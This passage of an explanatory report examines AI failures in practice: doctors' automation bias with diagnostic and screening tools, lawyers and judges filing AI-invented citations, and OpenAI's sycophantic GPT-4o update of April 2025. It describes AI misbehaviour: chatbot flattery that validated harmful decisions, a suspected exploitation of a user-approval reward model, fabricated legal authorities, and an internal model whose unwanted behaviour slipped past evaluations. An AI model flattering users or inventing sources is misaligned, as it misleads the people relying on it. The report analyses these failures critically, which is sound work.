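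The trial report attributes the whole difference to automation bias, but the design doesn't fully support that. The comparison group received good advice on the same three cases, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the missing benefit of good advice. A third group working without AI would have separated the two. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the trial had no untrained group. The trial therefore shows that the training did not prevent the effect, but not whether the training reduced it.

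*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included consultations in which doctors couldn't see the AI's advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant made by Medsys AI, with which at least one author is affiliated, produced suggestions every time but displayed them in only about half of the consultations. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the estimates are right, more than two thirds of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have occurred anyway, because difficult cases mislead doctors and software alike. Counting how often doctors agree with a wrong answer therefore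 exaggerates overreliance.

Effects have been larger in image reading. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Real systems make far fewer errors, so these figures do not predict what happens in a clinic.

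AI can also mislead by failing to mark a cancer. In a small British study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers looked at images with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The readers apparently took the lack of a mark as a sign that the image was normal.

Some of this is a general weakness in how people take advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. AI may still worsen the problem, since one system can give the same bad advice to thousands of doctors.

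### How calibration debt builds up

In these experiments, wrong advice was common. In everyday use it is rarer, which gives calibration debt, the growing gap between actual and warranted reliance, time to build up. Suppose an AI system is right on every routine case and on 80% of unusual ones, and one case in twenty is unusual. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.99.

A doctor who begins by checking every unusual case sees that the system is nearly always right, and gradually starts accepting 99% of its suggestions, whether or not the case is unusual. The system's accuracy on unusual cases justifies accepting only 80%, so the debt on those cases, meaning the gap between the two rates, has reached 19 percentage points.

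Experience corrects this very slowly. At 20 cases a week, the doctor sees one unusual case a week and receives one wrong suggestion every five weeks. If the doctor later learns of only one error in four, perhaps because the patient returns, the doctor gets one correction every 20 weeks, during which 399 of 400 cases seem to go well.

Reducing acceptance to 80% would remove the debt on paper, but it would not be enough, because a doctor who accepted a random 80% of the suggestions on unusual cases would still, on average, accept four fifths of the wrong ones and reject a fifth of the right ones. To rely on the AI well, a doctor has to be able to tell which suggestions are wrong, and that takes independent knowledge of the case.

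### Reviewers who cannot object

Organisations often require a person to approve each output to reduce the risk of error. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that this oversight can exist in name only if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. For example, a doctor with 60 drafts to approve in an hour has one minute for each, whatever the written procedure requires.

The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the task. An endoscopist can check a spot the AI has marked by looking at it. A diagnosis in fluent prose is harder to check because, Sánchez argues, checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis independently. A reviewer who sees only an AI summary of the patient's record may be unable to check the diagnosis at all, since the summary could omit an important detail.

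Even a reviewer who finds an error may hesitate to act on it. Sánchez describes a legal bind in which doctors may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation and for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one. Workplace rules can also discourage reviewers from using their authority to object, for example when approval takes one click but rejection requires a written explanation to a manager. Even people with the time, evidence and authority to check may not do so, as when lawyers filed AI-written citations without looking them up.

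Managers can't judge a review process by its approval rate alone, because both careful and careless reviewers can approve most drafts. Suppose a system produces 1,000 drafts and 20 are wrong. A careful reviewer who rejects those 20 and a careless one who rejects 20 at random both approve 98%, but the careless reviewer catches fewer than one error on average. Sánchez proposes tracking how often doctors override AI as a safety indicator, and acknowledges that this still needs validation. To tell the two reviewers apart, a manager needs cases with known answers, such as mistakes deliberately placed in the workflow (seeded errors).

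### Explanations, warnings and deciding first

Designers have tried to help reviewers by having the software explain its answer. But explanations do not reliably lead people to rely on a system as much as its accuracy warrants, according to Kasneci and Kasneci, who cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and Bo and colleagues (2025), among others.

The format of an AI's explanation appears to affect how accurately doctors diagnose. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning. The step-by-step account raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working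 alone. The other two formats produced no significant improvement.

The researchers conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify errors, but their figures on wrong advice give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step account 30.4% of the time and the single diagnosis 30.6% of the time. The step-by-step answers were also correct more often (80% of cases versus 75%), so radiologists who saw them had better advice. When all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

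The ranked list had the worst result. Radiologists adopted its first diagnosis in 80% of cases where both that diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Doctors use such lists to keep other possibilities in mind, and this one may have made them think somebody had already considered the alternatives.

Persuasive AI explanations are riskier for people who can't evaluate them. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a skin diagnosis experiment with nearly 800 participants. Explanations from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy held steady overall, but they deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

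That result supports asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before the software displays one. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. But a doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it against a better one. In a randomised trial of 50 American doctors that Sánchez reviews, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that some doctors had dismissed correct advice from GPT-4 because it contradicted their first impression. If so, asking doctors to commit first could strengthen those impressions and lead them to dismiss more good advice.

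Warnings about uncertainty have had some success. A randomised trial from 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a green, amber or red light with a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

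This remedy is the most promising because the light differs from case to case. But it warns the doctor only when the other models detect the error. They may easily detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted into an otherwise good answer, but still share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own. The light would then be green, giving the doctor even more reason to accept the wrong answer. The trial tested the two cues together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

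A general warning to be careful can do more harm than good. Suppose an AI system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor working alone would be right 80% of the time, whether or not the system is right. Suppose also that a warning makes the doctor ignore the system in a random tenth of cases. The doctor then overrides 90 correct suggestions and gets 18 of those cases wrong, and overrides 10 incorrect suggestions and gets 8 of those cases right. The warning reduces overreliance but causes ten more errors than it prevents.

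### Gains from AI and the cost to unaided work

The studies showing benefits from AI assistance are larger than those showing harms. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported mammogram reading raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. In colonoscopy, *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites an analysis of 28 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20% and reduced missed adenomas by 55%.

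Most of the additional adenomas are very small, however. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that some studies of routine practice have found smaller benefits, and that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports no significant increase in the detection rate in a trial at centres where detection was already high, although junior endoscopists benefited.

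Whether a clinic comes out ahead depends on how often its doctors work without the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain of 8.1 percentage points from an analysis of 20 trials. Suppose the software adds 8.1 points when it is on, and having it around costs 6.0 points when it is off. If *s* is the share of examinations with the software on, gains and losses balance when

8.1*s* = 6.0(1 − *s*), so *s* ≈ 0.43.

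The clinic then finds adenomas in more patients overall if it uses the software in more than 43% of examinations. But if the unaided endoscopists in those trials had already declined by the same 6.0 points, the true gain is only 2.1 points and the break-even share rises to 74%. The calculation combines results from different countries and assumes the Polish estimate of the decline is correct. If the Norwegian result is closer to the truth, unaided detection may not decline at all.

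Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving the software to trainees first, because they gain the most from it. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two of the doctors who wrote to the journal about the Polish study, worry that trainees who wait for the software's marks may never learn to search systematically. The Norwegian trainees did no worse after giving up the software, which is somewhat reassuring, but all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

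Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend regular periods of practice with the AI switched off. So do van de Sande and colleagues, who also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. That would let a clinic detect a decline like the Polish one in its own figures. However, patients examined with the AI off lose whatever benefit the software brings. Simulated examinations would avoid that, but they may not show how carefully a doctor searches at the end of a long list of real patients.

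## Invented citations in court filings

A legal citation is much easier to check than a diagnosis. A lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes, and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to do so. Yet lawyers have been citing cases invented by AI in court filings for more than three years. Engineers call these inventions *hallucinations*, false statements that a language model writes as fluently as true ones.

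The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records that two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court challenged the citations, the lawyers filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

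### One brief and five signatures

*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2026), a ruling in a patent case, shows how a whole team of lawyers can miss invented citations. It draws on sworn declarations from all five lawyers who signed the brief, so it is unusually clear about what each of them did.

Lexos had sued the retailer Overstock over patents on changing the appearance of a cursor. In June 2025 Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image". Overstock argued that Lexos could not prove its case without him.

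Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with more than thirty years' experience, wrote the response. After a first draft on 28 June, he asked ChatGPT for decisions that fitted the facts, added the results to the brief without checking them, and circulated it. For the second draft, he told ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order denying Overstock's motion, with supporting case law. The judge later remarked that the resulting authorities were "quite strong" and highly specific to the dispute. Real precedents seldom fit so well, which might have made a careful reader suspicious.

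| Lawyer | What he did with the brief | What he relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth, co-counsel | Wrote it with ChatGPT and left the citations unchecked | Meant to check them, and may have thought he already had |
| Michael Doell, junior associate | Added exhibit numbers and suggested small typographical fixes | Seth's seniority; nobody expected him to review the law |
| Kenneth Kula, senior counsel | Did not read it | Seth's overall responsibility for the brief |
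| Christopher Joe, lead counsel | Did not read it | His firm's ban on AI tools, which did not cover Seth |
| David Cooper, local counsel | Read it on the day it was due, then signed and filed it | Doell and Seth to have got the citations right |

Cooper came closest to catching the problem. Earlier in the same lawsuit he had noticed an incomplete citation in a draft, found the case and corrected it. This time no citation drew his attention, because he was reading for visible defects and the citations looked complete.

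When Seth pasted ChatGPT's output into the draft, only he knew where it came from and that nobody had checked it. The draft didn't mark those citations, so his colleagues saw the work of a senior patent lawyer, and the judge saw five signatures. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, each signature certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law, a duty that lawyers cannot delegate. But nobody looked up any of the cases, so the extra signatures added no protection. If Seth had marked each citation "from ChatGPT, unchecked", the others would have shared his uncertainty.

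Overstock's lawyers looked the cases up and attached a table of the errors to their next brief. Eight days later Lexos asked permission to file a corrected version of its own brief. The judge didn't learn of the problem for several months, because nothing in the court's list of filings mentioned misconduct. On 15 December, 161 days after Cooper had filed the original brief, she ordered Lexos's lawyers to explain themselves. In February 2026 she fined Seth $5,000, Kula and Joe $3,000 each and Cooper $1,000. Doell received only a public admonishment.

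### Real cases that do not support the claim

The judge listed eleven errors in the brief, and only one involved a case that does not exist. The others misused real cases. For example, the brief quoted a 2006 appeals decision, *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan*, as saying that courts should not exclude experts simply for applying an incorrect definition of a patent's terms. The quotation was invented, and the appeals court had actually upheld the exclusion of expert evidence that rested on an incorrect definition.

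Legal research companies try to prevent inventions with *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a model answers from documents that the software has just fetched. In a common design, the software converts the user's question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, **q** and **d**, that represent their meaning. It then ranks the passages by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

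similarity = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|).

The software adds the highest-ranked passages to the model's instructions, and the model writes an answer that cites them. Because the passages come from a database of real decisions, the model should be less likely to make up a case.

But a high similarity score shows only that a passage is about the same subject. A search for rulings on experts who used the wrong definition would probably rank *Liquid Dynamics* near the top, although it went against Lexos. A retrieved passage may also come from a dissent, a summary of the losing side's argument or a decision that a later court overturned. Even if the search finds the right passage, the model may overstate it or cite it for a sentence that came from its training. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may answer anyway.

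Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal AI tools in 2024. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), they found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. Their questions were deliberately hard and the products have changed since, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a lawyer would see hallucinations today. Still, the results undercut the marketing of the time. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), most of the main vendors overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

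In September 2026, a group called Haus Research checked 1,826 citations that Perplexity, a general AI search tool that shows its sources, gave for factual claims about 210 technology companies. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources* (2026) reports that 34.7% led to pages that would not open or that contained none of the cited figures. That total combines two faults, and a page that fails to open may still contain the right figure. The result is weak evidence about legal research because the claims concerned companies rather than case law, but it suggests that a visible source is little assurance that anyone could confirm the claim from it.

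In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, also used Perplexity to help draft and condense arguments. On 27 January 2026 the other side pointed out invented quotations and false accounts of cases in his brief. The next day he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. It still cited one decision for a general principle about company fiduciaries, but that decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain the principle. The correction made the error harder to find, because readers can no longer expose it by searching the decision for the quoted words.

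Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes lawyers for an American campaign group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, many of which counsel filed after learning of the problem.

### Errors in the court's own orders

Invented material does more damage in a court order than in a brief, because parties have to obey the order and later lawyers may cite it. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that two federal judges withdrew AI-assisted rulings in 2025 after litigants pointed out errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research. His order contained invented quotations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025).

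The other judge, Henry Wingate of Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case* (Robinson, 2026) gives the appeals court's account. Wingate's order of 20 July 2025 named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case and attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it. The state's lawyers reported the errors two days later. Wingate then replaced the order without explanation and called the inaccuracies "clerical". In October he wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity as a drafting assistant and that the draft had entered the public record without his chambers' usual review.

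The replacement order still cited an appeals decision that does not exist, and the citation remained after the news site Mississippi Today questioned it in July 2025. On 22 October 2026 the appeals court cancelled Wingate's later injunction and gave the case to another judge. The invented material was only part of the court's reasoning, because it also criticised his reading of Supreme Court precedents.

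Both judges' errors came to light because a party to the case had a reason to look for them. That check is valuable but can miss errors. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight faulty uses of legal authority in one motion and waited to see how the other side would respond. The other side flagged only one, a nonexistent quotation. Its lawyers may have noticed more without saying so, but a judge who relied on them would have learned of only one of the eight problems.

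### A consultancy report with no opposing side

A government that commissions a report usually has no opponent checking the footnotes. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm produced a report for the federal employment department on the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press said in October that Deloitte would repay the last instalment of its A$440,000 fee.

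Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed the errors after the department had published the report. One false reference credited a colleague of his with a book Rudge had never heard of, so the discovery depended on the right specialist happening to read the report. The revised version disclosed the use of a GPT-4o model and replaced the false references, but its recommendations stayed the same. Those recommendations may well be sound, but if they didn't change when their sources did, they probably weren't based on the original citations, much as in Rollo's corrected brief.

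After this episode, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, June 2026) described AI hallucinations in a report by another large consulting firm.

### What the database can and cannot count

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem for courts. He includes a case if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on material hallucinated by AI. An accusation by the other side is normally not enough, though he makes some exceptions at his discretion.

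The first two totals below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down* (2025). The third comes from Charlotin, and the latest comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

| Date | Cases in the database | Cases added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
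| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 4.6 |

Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. American cases are overrepresented because American court records are easier to obtain. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases* (Lee, 2026).

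The quarterly figures have started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which is plausible. But the latest figures will probably rise, because he seems to find many decisions long after the courts issue them. The database grew by 1,644 cases between mid-December 2025 and late November 2026, while the four quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. The other 250 or so apparently date from 2025 or earlier.

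A faulty filing enters the database only if somebody notices the error, the court discusses it in a decision and Charlotin finds that decision. Suppose one faulty filing in ten is recorded this way. The 462 cases in the first quarter would then represent 4,620 faulty filings. If the number of faulty filings stayed the same but only about 8.1% were recorded, the count would fall to 376, as it did in the third quarter. Detection could fall this much if models stopped inventing cases, which are easy to spot, and went on misdescribing real ones.

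The earlier growth is ambiguous for the same reason. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains it, since a better search should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a reasonable argument that Charlotin didn't merely get better at searching. But even a better search wouldn't find errors that judges and opposing lawyers overlooked at the time, because no decision mentions them.

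Calculating a rate also requires the number of filings that people prepared with AI, which nobody records. Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, but his database can't confirm it. Courts could get a better estimate by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. If 10 filings out of 1,000 contained invented material, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

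*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, which are easier to collect in bulk than court filings. It conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 were hallucinated. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Scientific papers rarely have an opposing party who gains from finding a false reference, so the rate in court filings could be quite different.

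### Sanctions, certificates and automatic checks

Courts have mostly responded with penalties, which ranged from $500 to $31,000 in the earlier cases that the Kansas judge reviewed. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes six-figure penalties and a suspension in later cases. Judges are also inconsistent. The library's *Oozing Into the Courts* contrasts an appeals court that declined to punish a lawyer for false citations, over one judge's dissent, with a Texas bankruptcy judge who was much less forgiving.

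A penalty deters people only if they expect to be caught. If the chance of detection is one in ten, a $5,000 fine costs $500 on average, and looking up every authority in a long brief could easily take more than $500 of a senior lawyer's time. Damage to a lawyer's reputation makes the real penalty considerably larger, but publicity has been a weak deterrent so far. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls expecting in 2023 that the Avianca story would deter lawyers from making the same mistake, and calls that expectation naive.

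The fall in cases during 2026 could be due to a late effect of sanctions, to better software or to weaker detection. Charlotin's records offer a partial test because they show whether a lawyer or a self-represented person used the AI. Sanctions should deter lawyers more, since lawyers can lose their licences and are more likely to hear about other people's fines. If sanctions work, cases involving lawyers should fall faster than those involving self-represented people, whereas better software should reduce both.

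Some judges now require a certificate as well. Under one order described by Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks these rules, a litigant had to name the AI tool, highlight the passages it had written and swear that they were accurate. Highlighting is the most useful of the three because it shows later readers which passages came from AI, information that was lost when Seth passed on his draft. A simple declaration about AI use would have helped little in his case, since the other four lawyers could all have sworn honestly that they knew of none.

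A certificate can also be false. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a ruling on a lawyer who said he had opened every case in full and compared each quotation word for word with the official text. The court found his statements lacked "any credibility".

Training and written policies have a similar weakness. Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. But Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and spared the firm because of its safeguards. That gives other firms a good reason to adopt such policies, even if they don't prevent errors.

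Automatic checks depend less on goodwill. Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers free tools that compare AI output with real court records, and Charlotin has built a reference checker. Looking up each citation in the Lexos brief would have exposed two of its eleven errors, the nonexistent case and a real case with the wrong reference. Searching the cited decisions for the quoted words would have exposed seven more. The last two misdescribe real cases without quoting them, so finding them would have required reading the decisions. If Seth had removed the quotation marks, as Rollo did, finding the other seven would have required that too.

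Language models can do some of that reading, but a lawyer who uses one to check another has to consider whether both would misread a decision in the same way. A simpler proposal, which Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) attributes to Shay Elbaum, is to require people to attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. This would probably have stopped the invented case in the Lexos brief, which the lawyers cited as an unpublished decision. The lawyers in *Mata* did supply copies, so somebody would still have had to compare those with the court's records.

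Firms can test their own checks by planting errors deliberately. These should include both invented cases and real cases that don't support the point they are cited for. The five lawyers who signed the Lexos brief would have missed both kinds.

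## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for invented citations, but usually nobody checks the advice a chatbot gives in private, and the person who asked may prefer a wrong answer if it is kinder. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, agreeing with, praising or reassuring a user more than the facts justify.

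Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. ChatGPT praised a business idea for selling excrement on a stick. When a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

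### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

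Detecting the fault took about three days, whereas it took roughly three years to detect that the sepsis alarm was missing patients. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and its praise for excrement on a stick was easy to recognise as a fault. Milder flattery could have lasted much longer. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so a user who noticed a warmer tone had little reason to suspect a new model.

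### Changes that looked good separately

To train a chatbot, OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of data, fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system rates them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the highly rated ones. The ratings combine several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

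The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose training rates each answer by

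score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval,

where *w* is the weight on users' approval. An honest answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer scores higher when

0.6 + 0.3*w* > 0.8 − 0.2*w*, so *w* > 0.4.

If *w* starts at zero and three changes each raise it by 0.15, the honest answer still scores higher after any one of them. All three together raise *w* to 0.45, and training begins to favour flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and the changes to memory and data may have worked differently, but testing each change alone would miss any effect that appears only when they are combined.

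Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that GPT-4o learned to exploit it. Lambert argues that when there are several rewards, reinforcement learning optimizes the simplest one. Lambert also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the question and rates the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs data has this weakness because the ratings come from the same users the answers flatter.

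However, user feedback is probably not the original source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three sycophancy tests on three families of open models, using versions saved after each stage of training. After learning from example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after the next stage, which trains on people's preferences between answers. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

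None of those models learned from ChatGPT's thumbs data, so the result doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation for a sudden change in April. It also fits the company's description of a main signal that restrained the model's existing tendency toward sycophancy. But it suggests that a good deal of sycophancy would remain without the thumbs signal.

### What the four checks could see

OpenAI put the combined model through four kinds of check before release.

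| Check | What it examined | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality | Sycophancy, which no deployment test tracked |
| Spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it | Faults that nobody had asked them to look for |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Ordinary users whom the model encourages in a bad decision |
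| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Whether an answer that users liked was good for them |

The offline evaluations and A/B tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's published rules required its models to avoid it, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it. OpenAI could block a launch over the results of safety evaluations, but not over tests for related faults such as hallucination and deception, which it mostly used to track progress. It therefore had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable numbers, and it chose to launch, a decision it later called wrong.

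In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to some users, leaves the rest on the old one and compares the two groups. This works well for faults that annoy people. But suppose users approve of 70% of the old model's answers, and the new model flatters in one conversation out of ten. If approval rises to 90% in those conversations and stays the same elsewhere, the overall rate is

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 90% = 72%.

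The test shows a two-point improvement that comes entirely from the fault, and adding a million more users would only make the company more confident in that improvement. Customers affected by the gray failures at Azure knew that something was wrong, but many ChatGPT users may have mistaken the fault for good service, so asking them how satisfied they were could not reveal it.

Experimental evidence suggests that people like being flattered by a chatbot. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"; Lee, 2026) describes a Stanford study with 2,405 participants. After one conversation with a flattering AI, people were surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up with the other person. They also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%.

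OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help if people eventually regret following bad advice and blame ChatGPT for it. But someone who loses a friend after a quarrel may never connect the loss with ChatGPT's assurance that they had done nothing wrong, and may keep rating ChatGPT highly.

A better test has a right answer that does not depend on what the user likes. One method is to describe the same quarrel to the model twice, once from each person's side, and ask each time whether the narrator is at fault. If the model answers no both times, it has contradicted itself.

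### Whether testers' impressions should stop a release

OpenAI has now committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good. Lambert criticizes the launch but explains why such a rule is hard to follow. A release involves hundreds of measurements, and models that feel slightly strange are common. Many programmers thought Claude 3.7 was worse than the version before it. Testers often struggle to say what is wrong, or whether anything is. Lambert also says the April model may have been a much better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate.

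A company that blocks every update its testers dislike could block many good ones. Suppose 5 in 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and about 19 of the 95 sound ones. The company would then stop 4 bad releases and about 19 good ones. It would also learn slowly which testers' impressions to trust, because faulty updates would be rare. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and at that pace one faulty update in twenty means about one every four years.

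Even experts with written criteria find it hard to judge answers consistently. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judged whether the model's answers about mental health were desirable, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each approved half of the answers at random would agree 50% of the time.

These are good reasons against giving every tester a veto, but developers can use a tester's impression to design a more specific test. In April, OpenAI could have asked its uneasy testers for examples, written a few hundred prompts in which users described bad plans, and compared the new model's answers with the old one's. That might have taken a few days, a short delay for an update that would reach 500 million people.

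OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. Georgetown Law pointed out in a July 2025 brief that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. It also asked how OpenAI had told users who received flattering answers that they raised safety concerns.

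Some problems will get past any fixed set of tests. In 2026 OpenAI reported that its deployment evaluations had missed unwanted behaviour in an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The company had limited access to the model and was monitoring its use, so it could pause access, write new tests, strengthen the safeguards and then restore access. Limited release is a sensible alternative to relying on impressions, but the A/B test in April 2025 was already a limited release. Such a release helps only if the people monitoring it look for specific faults as well as approval.

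### Failures that build up over a conversation

A tester who reads one answer at a time can miss behavior that changes gradually over a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer after many more messages.

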